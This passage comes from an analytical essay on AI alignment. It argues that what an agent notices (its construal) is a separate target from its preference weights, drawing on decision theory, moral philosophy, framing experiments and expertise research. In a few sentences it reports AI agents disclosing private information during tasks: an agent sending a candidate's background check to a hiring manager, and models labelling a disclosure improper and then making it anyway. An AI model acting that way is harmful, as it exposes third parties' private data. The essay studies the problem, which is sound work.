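|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −600 | −594 | 1 | 595 |

Suppose noticing the customers lowers an assistant's score by two points. An assistant with a weight of −6 then scores higher by ignoring them, while one with a weight of −600 scores higher by thinking of them. Unlike in the simple model, a larger negative weight makes noticing more worthwhile.

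Only one of the two terms in the formula depends on what the planner wants. An assistant with a weight of −6 redacts the file if the penalty for noticing the exposure is half a point, but another with the same weights sends it unredacted if the penalty is two points. Under the theory, agents can therefore rank outcomes identically and still construe the same situation differently. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* relies on this possibility when it infers a driver's construal from their behaviour, which would be unnecessary if the driver's goals already determined it.

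People with the same goal differ in what they notice. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one that tracked the eye movements of 35 people. Attention seemed to act like a spotlight. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, even when those neighbours made no difference to the route. Some participants also consistently concentrated on one half of the screen. The strength of this habit in mazes where the relevant obstacles lay mostly on one side correlated at 0.88 with its strength in the other mazes.

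These differences hardly affected what people did, however. Participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds, with little deviation from the best route. They were even faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the theoretical ideal. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) offer better evidence that a construal can mislead someone in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*. They wanted to explain why people who plan flexibly can also be strikingly rigid, for instance when they fail to see a new use for a familiar object. Their model adds a penalty for switching from one representation to another. In two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, it explained when participants performed well or badly and how long they took. A planner penalized for switching will sometimes keep a representation that suited an earlier problem, so what it notices depends on its history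 as well as its goals.

It is also unclear how an agent could use the formula, because an assistant would already have to think of the customers to work out what it would gain by thinking of them. The maze researchers avoided this problem by having a computer plan with every possible set of obstacles, and they warn that their procedure is not meant to describe how people find a construal. A real agent needs shortcuts, such as looking for the kinds of thing that mattered last time, and these can serve its values badly without the agent finding out.

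The strongest challenge comes from very capable systems. If a system could represent and search through every detail with no computational effort, C(c) would be zero, and an optimal planner would include every effect that could improve its plan. Aligning its weights would then be enough. Current agents are not obviously close to this. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra that sent a hiring manager a candidate's background check almost certainly had the capacity to represent the record. But it may have given the candidate's privacy a low weight, so the case does not settle the matter.

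### Values as policies of attention

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), Joe Edelman draws a much closer connection by arguing that a person's values are certain ways of paying attention. He points out that people rarely find their options ready-made. Someone choosing between witty remarks has already decided to look for witty remarks and tried out several in their head. Edelman calls a standing decision of this kind an attentional policy, and thinks it reveals more about the person than their choice of remark.

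Some attentional policies are merely useful. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who doesn't. Someone who decides to be more honest with friends may notice benefits too, but she takes them as a sign that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement, and he counts a policy as one of a person's values when she adopts it for this kind of reason. One of his tests is whether the person would let a clone take over the task. Most drivers would let the clone watch the road, but someone who values honesty would want to be honest with her friends herself.

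In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI. They criticise the two usual ways of telling a system what people value. A preference ordering records that someone chose A over B but not why, so an addiction can look like a value. A written principle such as "be helpful" leaves open whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They call instead for "thick" models of value, which specify how values are structured and justified without dictating which values people should hold.

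For example, an interview method by Klingefjord and colleagues asks people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If asked for their preferences, people would split over what she should do, and if asked an open question, they would answer with slogans. The method instead asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

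If Edelman is right, the argument for two targets divides them in the wrong place. Someone who stops looking for chances to be honest has lost some of her honesty, so her values cannot stay the same while her attention changes. But his account still needs a ranking. When two witty remarks occur to him, he has to prefer one. He would also like his speech to be kind, honest, tactful and inspiring, but he can't attend to all of these at once and must decide which matters most. A person can also hold a policy but fail to carry it out, much like the web-browsing agents that resolved to keep a fact private and then revealed it with a click.

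Edelman's view makes construal a more important target, because he applies the word "values" to attention, while most alignment work applies it to preference weights. On his view, a developer who fitted weights to people's choices without asking what they were looking for could miss their values entirely.

His view also covers how an agent comes to have its options, which the simple model leaves out. He describes a woman, Janet, who takes a miserable job and explains that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. She will have considered many ways of taking responsibility if that policy guided her search, but a narrower range if she was desperate to feed her children. She ends up with the same job either way. In the customer-file example, the redacted file was on the assistant's list from the start. An assistant that never looks for ways to protect third parties might not think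 of redacting anything, and it can't choose an option that hasn't occurred to it, however much weight it gives to exposure.

### Seeing rightly as part of being good

A tradition in moral philosophy treats the way a person sees a situation as part of her character. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother-in-law finds his wife good-hearted but vulgar, noisy and tiresomely childish, yet behaves perfectly towards her. In time she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple, high-spirited and youthful. Murdoch asks us to suppose that the younger woman has since emigrated or died, so the change cannot consist in how the mother-in-law treats her.

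A list of weighted features captures this badly. "Vulgar" and "refreshingly simple" both describe and judge, so the mother-in-law cannot replace one with the other without changing her opinion of the young woman. On a natural reading, however, she disliked vulgarity and liked simplicity all along, and changed her mind only about which of them the young woman showed. Her ranking of qualities then stayed fixed while her construal changed. Her values did prompt the second look, since someone with no wish to be fair would not have bothered. But this took a while, and until then she had the wrong picture of the young woman despite having the same wish to be fair.

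The philosopher John McDowell makes a bolder claim about fully virtuous people. A self-controlled person feels temptation and resists it. Haug (2022) explains in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* that McDowell thinks virtue is clearly distinct from self-control only if the virtuous person's reasons for acting badly are "silenced". This means that for her they are not reasons at all, rather than reasons that are outweighed.

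In the customer file example, an assistant that notices the exposure and weighs it against the time saved prefers the redacted file by one point. If the supplier's request becomes urgent and the weight on time doubles, the full file scores 12 − 6 = 6 and the redacted file 4 − 1 = 3, so the assistant sends the full file. If noticing the exposure instead silences the time saved, the assistant compares only −6 with −1 and sends the redacted file, however urgent the request. No finite weight on exposure would have the same effect, because a sufficiently urgent request could always outweigh it.

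So far this supports treating construal as a target, but McDowell's view also challenges the claim that construal and preference weights are separate targets. If anyone who truly saw a situation as the virtuous person sees it would act as she does, then the indifferent assistant, which sees the customers' names and sends them anyway, has not seen the situation properly. Aligning what an agent takes into account would then align its ranking as well, and construal would be the only target needed.

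Critics find silencing psychologically unrealistic. In *Virtue and Continence*, Liberti (2022) describes one worry, that the virtuous person would suffer no real loss when she gives up something valuable. Vigani (2019) replies in *Virtuous Construal* that silencing has a narrower scope than critics suppose, so the virtuous need not be detached or unfeeling. She uses the psychological notion of subjective construal to explain their distinctive way of seeing.

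Even if Vigani is right about virtuous people, we can't assume that a trained AI system resembles them. Language models can correctly label a disclosure as improper and then make it anyway, which looks a lot like noticing a problem without caring about it. A defender of McDowell could reply that labelling the problem isn't really noticing it. That reply makes the view hard to test, because only proper action would then prove that a model had properly noticed the problem.

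A more modest link between attention and character is easier to accept. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell's *Virtue and Salience* explores two ways in which salience properly affects judgements of whether someone is virtuous or vicious. People do seem to judge this way. A colleague who never notices that someone has been left out of the conversation comes across as less kind than one who does. But her failure to notice is only evidence about how much she cares, since she may be kind but tired.

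### Salience as the weight itself

Salience can also be a matter of degree, in which case it starts to look like a preference weight. Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Salient Preference Dynamics*, propose that an agent ranks options by

Σ sⱼ · vⱼ(xⱼ)

where vⱼ is the value the agent puts on feature j of an option and sⱼ is how salient that feature is. The saliences add up to 1. In their example, a student is choosing between degrees in computer science and medicine. Medicine leads to a higher salary, which the student values at 80 against 50 for computer science, but it is also harder, so on difficulty it gets 10 against 20. When both features are equally salient, medicine wins by 45 to 35. When difficulty has a salience of 0.8 and salary 0.2, computer science wins by 26 to 24.

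The shift in attention changes how much difficulty counts against salary, which a preference weight is supposed to determine. The model still has two parts that are separate by design, so this overlap doesn't make construal and weights the same thing. Hyland and colleagues prove that preferences take the model's form if and only if they satisfy six axioms, and in that form the value functions stay fixed while salience varies. The importance of one feature relative to another depends partly on attention, while the values cover what the student thinks of each salary and each level of difficulty. A developer who fitted weights to choices the student made during a week of worrying about exams would mistake that temporary worry for a lasting value.

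Because the saliences add up to 1, drawing attention to one feature takes attention away from the others. In the simple model, an assistant that starts to consider exposure keeps weighing time and effort as before. If attention works as Hyland and colleagues suggest, a reminder about exposure would also make the assistant care less about time, at least for the moment. Their argument is mathematical and doesn't show which description fits people or machines.

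Tiefenbeck and colleagues found that drawing people's attention to their resource use in real time reduced energy consumption for the targeted activities by 22%. The feedback may have changed what people noticed without changing their values. But it also told them how much they were using, which many of them may not have known.

### Understanding as a third cause of action

*In Support of Persuasion*, by the philosopher Frederic Schick (2003), treats construal as a separate cause of action. The usual theory explains an action by the agent's desire to do something of a certain sort and belief that this action is of that sort. Schick holds that the agent must also *see* the action as being of that sort.

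A story George Orwell told about fighting in the Spanish Civil War illustrates the idea. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not shoot. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists and knew which side the man was on, but a man struggling with his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature, and he no longer felt like shooting.

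The assistant that knows the file exposes customers but does not apply that knowledge is in a similar position. During the task, it treats the file as just an attachment the supplier wants. On the usual theory, its knowledge and its concern for the customers should be enough to make it redact the file. On Schick's theory, it lacks the right understanding of what it is doing.

A defender of the usual theory can reply that the assistant's belief was stored but inactive, so no third cause is needed. This would mostly be a dispute about what to call the fault, because the developer would still have to repair something other than how much the assistant cares or what it would say if asked.

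More seriously, Schick's theory leaves its central notion undefined. He writes that he has "no answer" to the question of what these "seeings" are, because he considers the concept too basic to define without circularity. Schick (1991) had already used people's understandings to resolve many problems, including weakness of will and several famous puzzles in decision theory. An undefined factor that explains so much may only be a name for whatever beliefs and desires fail to explain. To test whether it is more than that, researchers would need evidence of how an agent understands its situation that does not depend on the action they want to explain. The maze experiments drew such evidence from people's memory and mouse movements.

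### Which kinds of dependence would defeat the argument

The argument for treating construal and preference weights as separate targets would fail outright if two agents with the same preference ranking and the same information always took the same features into account. A developer who got the weights right would then also get the construal right. Value-guided construal comes closest to this, but only for a planner that thinks without effort, has no habits and searches perfectly for what matters. The further a real agent is from that ideal, the more its construal can go wrong even when its weights are right.

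Treating construal and weights as separate targets could also fail if the two are distinct but cannot be changed one at a time. For example, if training an assistant to think of third parties also altered how much it valued speed or honesty, developers could not change its construal alone. If the side effect were small, they could measure the weights again afterwards and correct them, but an unpredictable side effect would be much worse.

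McDowell's kind of dependence would defeat only half of the conclusion that construal and preferences are separate targets. If seeing a situation rightly guarantees caring rightly, an agent with an aligned construal will also have an aligned preference ranking. A developer who trains only on preferences relies on the converse, that an agent with an aligned ranking will also have an aligned construal, and this doesn't follow.

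The argument is compatible with values influencing what an agent notices. People who care about something tend to learn to look for it, as the mother-in-law eventually did, so raising an agent's concern for third parties may well make it somewhat more likely to notice them. How far developers can rely on this depends on how much what an agent notices still varies when its concern stays the same. One way to investigate this in people is to present the same choice in different words and see whether they choose differently.

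## What framing experiments on people show

People often choose differently when only the wording changes. It is harder to tell whether they noticed something different about the situation, because new wording can also change what they compare an outcome with, what they infer about the speaker, or what they expect other people to do.

### Six hundred lives

In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. They described the programmes' outcomes as lives saved to one group of 152 students and as lives lost to another group of 155.

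| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Share choosing the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

Under both wordings, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the gamble has the same odds. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in the Many Labs replication project and found a clear effect, though it was only about half as large as the original.

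Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which divides a choice into two phases. A person first frames the problem, which includes settling on a neutral reference point, and then evaluates each outcome as a gain or a loss from that point. The value function is S-shaped, so each additional life saved or lost counts a little less than the one before.

A square root has roughly this shape. If saving n lives is worth √n, the sure programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure programme wins. If losing n lives is worth −√n, the sure programme is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble wins. The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which favour the same choices. People usually mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, but this doesn't change the choice here, because doubling both negative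 values still leaves the gamble ahead.

In prospect theory, the wording changes the reference point but not the value function. Readers of the first version compare the outcome with everybody dying, and readers of the second compare it with everybody living. This is a change of construal because the two groups classify the outcome differently, though both consider the same feature, lives. The theory therefore supports separating how people picture a choice from how they evaluate it, but it explains little about salience.

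The wording may also have affected which facts people considered. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and "400 people will die" doesn't mention the 200 who survive. When Anton Kühberger (1995) stated both outcomes of the sure programme, the framing effect disappeared. Some readers of the short version may have overlooked the missing outcome, as the unnoticing agent would. Others may have taken "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make them misinformed instead. Stating both outcomes would help both groups.

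### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie think that psychologists have been too quick to treat two descriptions as equivalent. Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, but the speaker's choice between them may still tell a listener something. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie call two frames "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame.

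The argument uses only Bayes's rule. Suppose doctors are more likely to quote a treatment's mortality rate when that rate is unusually high. A patient who hears "20% of patients die within five years" then has more reason than one who hears "80% survive" to think the treatment is worse than average. If she does not know the normal rate, she is right to like the treatment less. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea for ground beef, where "75% lean" may suggest that beef is typically less lean than that.

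Speakers do seem to choose words in this way. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tended to report whichever colour had come up more than expected.

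Listeners pick up on this without being aware of it. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full glass of water and one empty glass, had them pour water from one to the other, and asked for "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the glass that had started out full than people asked for a half-full one. Follow-up questions indicated that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

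Sher and McKenzie are more cautious about the disease problem. They gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half of all speakers favour each programme, the chance that a speaker who describes the sure programme as saving lives favours it is 81/(81 + 48), or about 63%. If the speaker mentions deaths, the chance is about 27%.

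A committee might reasonably give some weight to that hint. However, most people in this experiment described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and lives lost, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's respondents read about only one or the other. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leaked information matters much in the original problem. Leaked information better explains the beef and medical treatment cases. In those cases the wording changes people's beliefs, and it need not change their values or which features they consider.

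### The name of the game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, changed even less. They had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. The payoffs and the rest of the instructions were the same. Dormitory advisers had picked out the students as especially likely either to cooperate or to defect, so the experiment could compare the effect of the game's name with that of a player's reputation.

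Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher when the game was called the Community Game, but players' reputations did not predict who cooperated. If reputation reflects how much someone cares about others, and the name affects only how players construe the game, then construal mattered far more than preference weights. But the advisers who judged reputation knew the students from shared housing and may have known little about how they would play for money. With 48 players, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of reputation.

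A second study used 40 Israeli pilot trainees and called the games "Kommuna" and "Bursa" (stock exchange). The trainees again cooperated more, and expected more cooperation from each other, in "Kommuna". Their flight instructors did not expect the name to affect how much the trainees cooperated.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments on labels, with differences in cooperation ranging from the original 34.6 points down to −8.9, where people cooperated less under a "Community" name than under a "Banker" name. The effect tends to be weaker in games with more than two players. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions in a group game under the name "Wall Street". Its later version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024),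 reports the lowest contributions when the name was "Community" and the players were called "first movers" and "second movers" instead of "leaders" and "followers". A name apparently has no fixed effect, even when its ordinary meaning seems obvious.

### Expecting a different partner

*Social Framing Effects* (Mollerstrom, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012), the largest of the two-player replications, also tested why the name matters. In it, 448 students in Stockholm each made a single choice for real money. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 kronor, and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 5. In the ordinary version of the game, 26.4% cooperated when it was called the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9% when it was called the "Community Game".

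The name could have made players care more about each other. But it could also have changed what they expected, which matters to anyone who is willing to cooperate only with a cooperator. Suppose a player dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner as much as she would dislike losing 40 kronor. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 80 − 40 = 40 to her, less than the 50 she gets by cooperating. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, her two options are worth

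cooperate: 50p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 45p

defect: 40p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 20p

She cooperates if p is above 0.6. If the name "Community" raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, she switches from defecting to cooperating, although she considers the same features and gives them the same weights as before.

To test this, Mollerstrom and colleagues had a computer choose for the partner, cooperating as often as real players had when the game had the same name. The name then stopped making a difference. This result doesn't quite fit the simple calculation above, since a player who thought the name affected real players should have expected it to affect the computer's choices too. Mollerstrom and colleagues suggest that people's goodwill depends on what kind of person they think they are facing, and a computer's cooperative move is no evidence that the partner is kind.

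Mollerstrom and colleagues' computer experiment can't rule out another explanation. The name "Community" may lead people to see the game as a dealing between neighbours, and they may stop seeing it that way when a computer plays the neighbour's part. Their experiment with turns is harder to explain this way. The second player had a human partner and already knew what the partner had done, so didn't have to guess. If the name made people care more about their partners, or think of a community they would otherwise have overlooked, it should still have affected the second player. It had no detectable effect on either player. Mollerstrom and colleagues concede that a single experiment comparing simultaneous play with turns would have been better evidence.

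Other research suggests that framing works through expectations. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, varied whether a game was framed as giving or taking. The framing affected behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no move to predict. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, the effect of the name disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them.

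Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, give construal a larger role. They propose that the name of a game affects how much people see their interests as conflicting. Expectations may change too, because someone who thinks of the game as a contest will probably expect the other player to compete. But under this proposal, that change would start with how people classify the situation.

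### Players who set their values aside

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* comes closest to providing evidence that a name changes salience. It describes an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. The researchers first measured how much each person cared about others by having them divide money between themselves and a stranger. Participants then played a game in groups of four, in which each person could keep 20 points or contribute some to a common pot. Each session used one of four names for the game, one of which was neutral.

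People cared about others nearly as much under the name "Community" as under "Wall Street", and they contributed nearly the same amount when they played once (11.2 and 11.5 points). But caring about others correlated strongly with contributing in the Community Game (0.64) and only weakly in the Wall Street Game (0.21). The researchers suggest that the name "Wall Street" led people to disregard their own social preferences. In the simple model, the name would switch off the m for other people's welfare without changing its weight.

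But the evidence for this is thin. Only 48 people played under each name, and once the analysis included what players expected of others, the difference between the two games was smaller than its margin of error. Participants also said how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. These answers don't depend on what participants expected others to give, so a name that suppressed concern for others should have lowered them, but people in the Wall Street Game offered slightly more than those in the Community Game.

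Over ten further rounds, players contributed an average of 11.2 points under "Community" and 7.4 under "Wall Street". Players who cared more about others accounted for most of this difference. Their contributions fell from 76% of their points in the first round to 67% in the last in the Community Game, and from 49% to 29% in the Wall Street Game. But everyone could see the results of each round, so players who expected little from the group could give less, and those low contributions could make the group more pessimistic.

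### What an experiment on salience would hold fixed

To change only what people notice, an experimenter would have to describe every option in full, so that no wording supplied a missing fact. Participants would need to know that the wording was chosen by coin toss, so that they had no reason to take it as a recommendation. If the choice involved other people, participants would have to see what those people chose before choosing themselves. The reference point would also have to stay the same across wordings, which rules out most of the wordings that framing researchers favor.

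The experimenter would also need to measure people's weights separately and, as in the maze experiments, use something other than their choice to find out what they noticed. Even then, no description would be entirely neutral, because people bring their own associations to a game with a plain name. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that these associations matter about as much as the labels experimenters supply.

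Neither of the two famous experiments comes close to meeting this standard. They show that people's choices can change even when the facts and incentives an outside observer would list stay the same. But the most likely causes are a new reference point in one experiment and new expectations in the other. Similar tests on language models have the same problem.

### Copying a frame or correcting it

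Most economists and psychologists regard a reversal like the one in the disease problem as a mistake. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) treats invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice, as a basic condition for any theory of how people ought to choose. Their earlier paper compares frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If one peak looks taller than another from one spot and shorter from the next, at least one of those impressions must be wrong.

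On this view, a system meant to share people's construals should correct their frames, and sometimes the right correction is clear. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of them. Combined, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better in every respect, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people were shown the combined bets, all of them chose the better one. An assistant that combined the bets for its user would be correcting her frame, and she would almost certainly welcome it.

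No such addition settles the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman think people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but admit it isn't obvious which of the two preferences they should give up. A system can't avoid the difficulty by averaging. Pooling both groups' answers regardless of wording would show that 53% chose the gamble, which would suggest that people barely mind which programme they get, even if almost everyone in both groups had a clear preference. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", which may help with a purchase but is less useful for deciding which strangers will live.

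Sher and McKenzie accept invariance only for descriptions that are information equivalent. If a doctor's choice of "survival rate" hints that the treatment is good, an assistant that rewrites the phrase in neutral terms discards evidence. But an assistant that repeats the phrase also passes on the hint, perhaps without any grounds of its own for recommending the treatment. Similarly, a system that ignored the word "Community" in a game's name might misjudge what the other players were about to do, but it should treat the name as a clue about them and stop relying on it once it can see how they behave.

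The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects the invariance requirement itself. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he argues that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under different frames, even when one knows it is the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks each description brings out real reasons, and that Agamemnon can feel the force of both without being confused or inattentive.

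A defender of invariance will reply that the sacrifice is both pious and murderous, so Agamemnon should weigh the two together and reach one verdict. Dietrich and List's theory can also describe him with a single ranking, since the two frames draw his attention to different facts. The reply depends on Agamemnon having a settled view of the act as a whole. Bermúdez's argument is strongest when it is doubtful that he has one. It is much weaker for the disease problem, since it is hard to see what reason "400 will die" brings out that "200 will be saved" does not.

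If Bermúdez is right, a system that copied whichever frame Agamemnon was using would miss what he cares about under the other frame, and one that corrected him to a single "true" description would have to choose which of his concerns to discard. A better system would show him both descriptions while he decides. His values would be harder to learn, because a choice he made under one description would not reveal how he ranks the same act under the other.

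## What experts notice that novices miss

A new wording can change what people believe as well as what they notice. Studies of expertise avoid this problem by giving an expert and a novice the same chessboard or scan, with the same instructions. Both want to do well, so different preference weights are unlikely to explain any difference in what they see. But experts also know more, and that knowledge can be just as hard to separate from noticing.

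### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead (Chase and Simon, 1973, *Perception in Chess*). But masters thought of good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

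Chase and Simon studied this ability in a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. On the first attempt, they placed this many pieces correctly, on average:

| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces on the board) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 |
| Strong amateur | about 8 | about 7 |
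| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 |

Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces from real positions at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, later research found that masters do slightly better on random boards too, so scattering the pieces probably reduces their advantage a great deal but doesn't eliminate it.

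Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees several pieces as one familiar unit, which they call a chunk. Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, so someone who remembers 20 pieces must be fitting four or five into each. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

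The master complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange. With nine calmer positions, the master's recall rose from 62% to 81%. The master recognized four of those nine games but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so familiarity with patterns helped rather than familiarity with particular games.

The study had one player at each level, so the exact numbers mean little, though they agree with de Groot's. But the players all had the same goal, because the experimenters set it. The beginner wanted to remember the board and could see every piece, but did not see the groups the pieces formed.

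### Sorting physics problems

Construal also includes how someone classifies a situation. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked each person to sort the problems by solution method, without using pencil and paper.

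The undergraduates and the doctoral students both sorted the physics problems into between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped them differently. The undergraduates put together problems about the same objects. All eight paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about a block on an inclined plane. The doctoral students put together problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out more before they could classify a problem.

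Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two were identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one course sorted the problems by surface features, and put two momentum problems under energy because they mentioned energy. A physics professor grouped all but one of the problems by the intended law. Mason and Singh's *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* describes such sorting as one of several proxies for problem-solving skill, so it is indirect evidence at best.

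Another task shows how the two kinds of classification lead to different solutions. A block is dropped onto a spring, and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression. One expert suspected a conservation of energy problem as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. A novice thought of gravity and springs, wrote down the two forces (F = Mg and F = −kx), and set them equal. That gives a compression of Mg/k, which is where the block would eventually come to rest. The falling block overshoots that point, and by conservation of energy the maximum compression is more than twice as large.

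When Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the two groups largely agreed. The experts circled fewer words, and the novices had circled nearly all of those too. But the experts also identified "second-order features", which the problem never states and the reader has to derive, such as the absence of external forces or a before-and-after contrast.

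In these problems, a novice is more like the agent that lacks the concept than the agent that fails to notice. Pointing out a word would not help a novice who has already circled it. Similarly, an AI assistant could register the phrase "home address" in a customer file but fail to infer that sending the file would expose someone.

### What fire commanders remember

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), they interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers compared options at only 18 of these points and had to invent a course of action at another 11. At the remaining 127, they recognized a familiar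 kind of situation and did what usually works there.

A fire officer once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what looked like the source of the fire, in the rear. He noticed that the water had less effect than he expected and that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

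The story combines the officer's recollection with the researchers' guess about what caused his decision. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. Only 19 of the incidents had happened in the previous year, and four were more than five years old. Most officers said they had not been choosing between options, so the interviewers had to ask what else was possible and sometimes suggested alternatives themselves. The researchers often inferred how an officer had decided, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike. They did ask about deliberate comparisons first, which should have worked against their main finding.

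Klein and colleagues also interviewed no novices, since even the least experienced officer had served for 12 years. At a chemical plant fire, one commander used water to cool the storage tanks, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were cool enough, and then switched to foam. Klein and colleagues say that a novice might have started with foam, or used both at once and diluted the foam, but that is a guess. Cohen Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), who analysed video recordings of real incidents in the UK, argue that retrospective accounts provide only "relatively remote clues" to how commanders decide. The interviews are a good source of ideas about what experts notice, but they cannot establish that noticing explains the experts' decisions.

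### When experience narrows attention

Experience can also make people miss things. In a well-known 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, radiologists searched stacks of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Five slices in the last stack contained a picture of a gorilla measuring 29 by 50 millimetres, and 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it.

The experiment shows that experts can overlook something in plain view when they are searching for something else. It does not show that their training caused this, and the comparison group suggests otherwise. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) lists results for 25 people without medical training who did the same task, and all 25 missed the gorilla.

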